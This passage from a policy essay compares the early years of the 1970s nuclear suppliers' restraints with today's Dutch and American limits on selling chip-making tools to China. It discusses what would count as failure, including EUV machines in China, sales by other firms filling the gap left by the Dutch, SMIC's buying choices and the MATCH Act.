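Comparing a three-year-old policy with one that is half a century old is unfair because the older one has had far more time to fail. Dutch licensing began 39 months ago, and the equivalent point after West Germany's announcement of June 1977 was September 1980.

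At that point the suppliers' group had not held a full meeting for three years. Pakistan had working centrifuges, and Brazil's navy had started developing its own. France and West Germany had kept their promises not to sell more reprocessing plants, but neither had extended its promise to enrichment. The policy therefore appeared to be failing even though the suppliers were keeping their promises. The arrangement revived only in the 1990s, after a war had exposed Iraq's programme.

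The chip-tool limits look stronger than the nuclear limits did after the same number of years. The governments are still talking, the lists of controlled items have grown, and China has no EUV machine in production. But China began with a large chip industry and hundreds of imported machines, while Pakistan began with stolen drawings. A state programme with billions to spend is also developing Chinese machines, so the limits have less time to work before a substitute appears.

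### What would count as failure

The clearest sign that the nuclear arrangement had failed would be a member of the suppliers' group selling an enrichment or reprocessing plant to a country that has neither the technology nor nuclear weapons. An exception like India's that covered sensitive plants would be nearly as bad. South Korea is the case to watch because the United States, which pressed it in 1975 to give up a French reprocessing plant, said in November 2025 that it would support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for civilian purposes. If American or European firms supplied the plant, the restraint of the 1970s would be over for at least one close ally.

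One obvious sign that the chip-tool limits no longer held would be proof that an EUV machine is making chips in China, whoever built it. Another would be backfilling, such as Nikon of Japan selling a Chinese factory the kind of immersion machine that the Dutch had refused it. Either would be hard to hide for long, because other companies would complain. A quiet loosening of licences would be much harder to detect, and outsiders might notice only when sales figures stopped making sense.

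Chinese purchases will probably give the earliest warning that Chinese tools can replace imported ones. As long as SMIC buys every ASML machine it can get, the Chinese alternatives are not good enough. If SMIC started choosing Aishengna machines while ASML ones were still available, the limit on immersion DUV would have lost most of its purpose.

The arrangement could also fail even if the machines stay out of China. According to Ma, Sjoerdsma has said that if the MATCH Act becomes law, the Dutch will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU. Washington might enforce it anyway, and ASML might comply because it needs American parts. The sales would then stop without the Dutch government's agreement.
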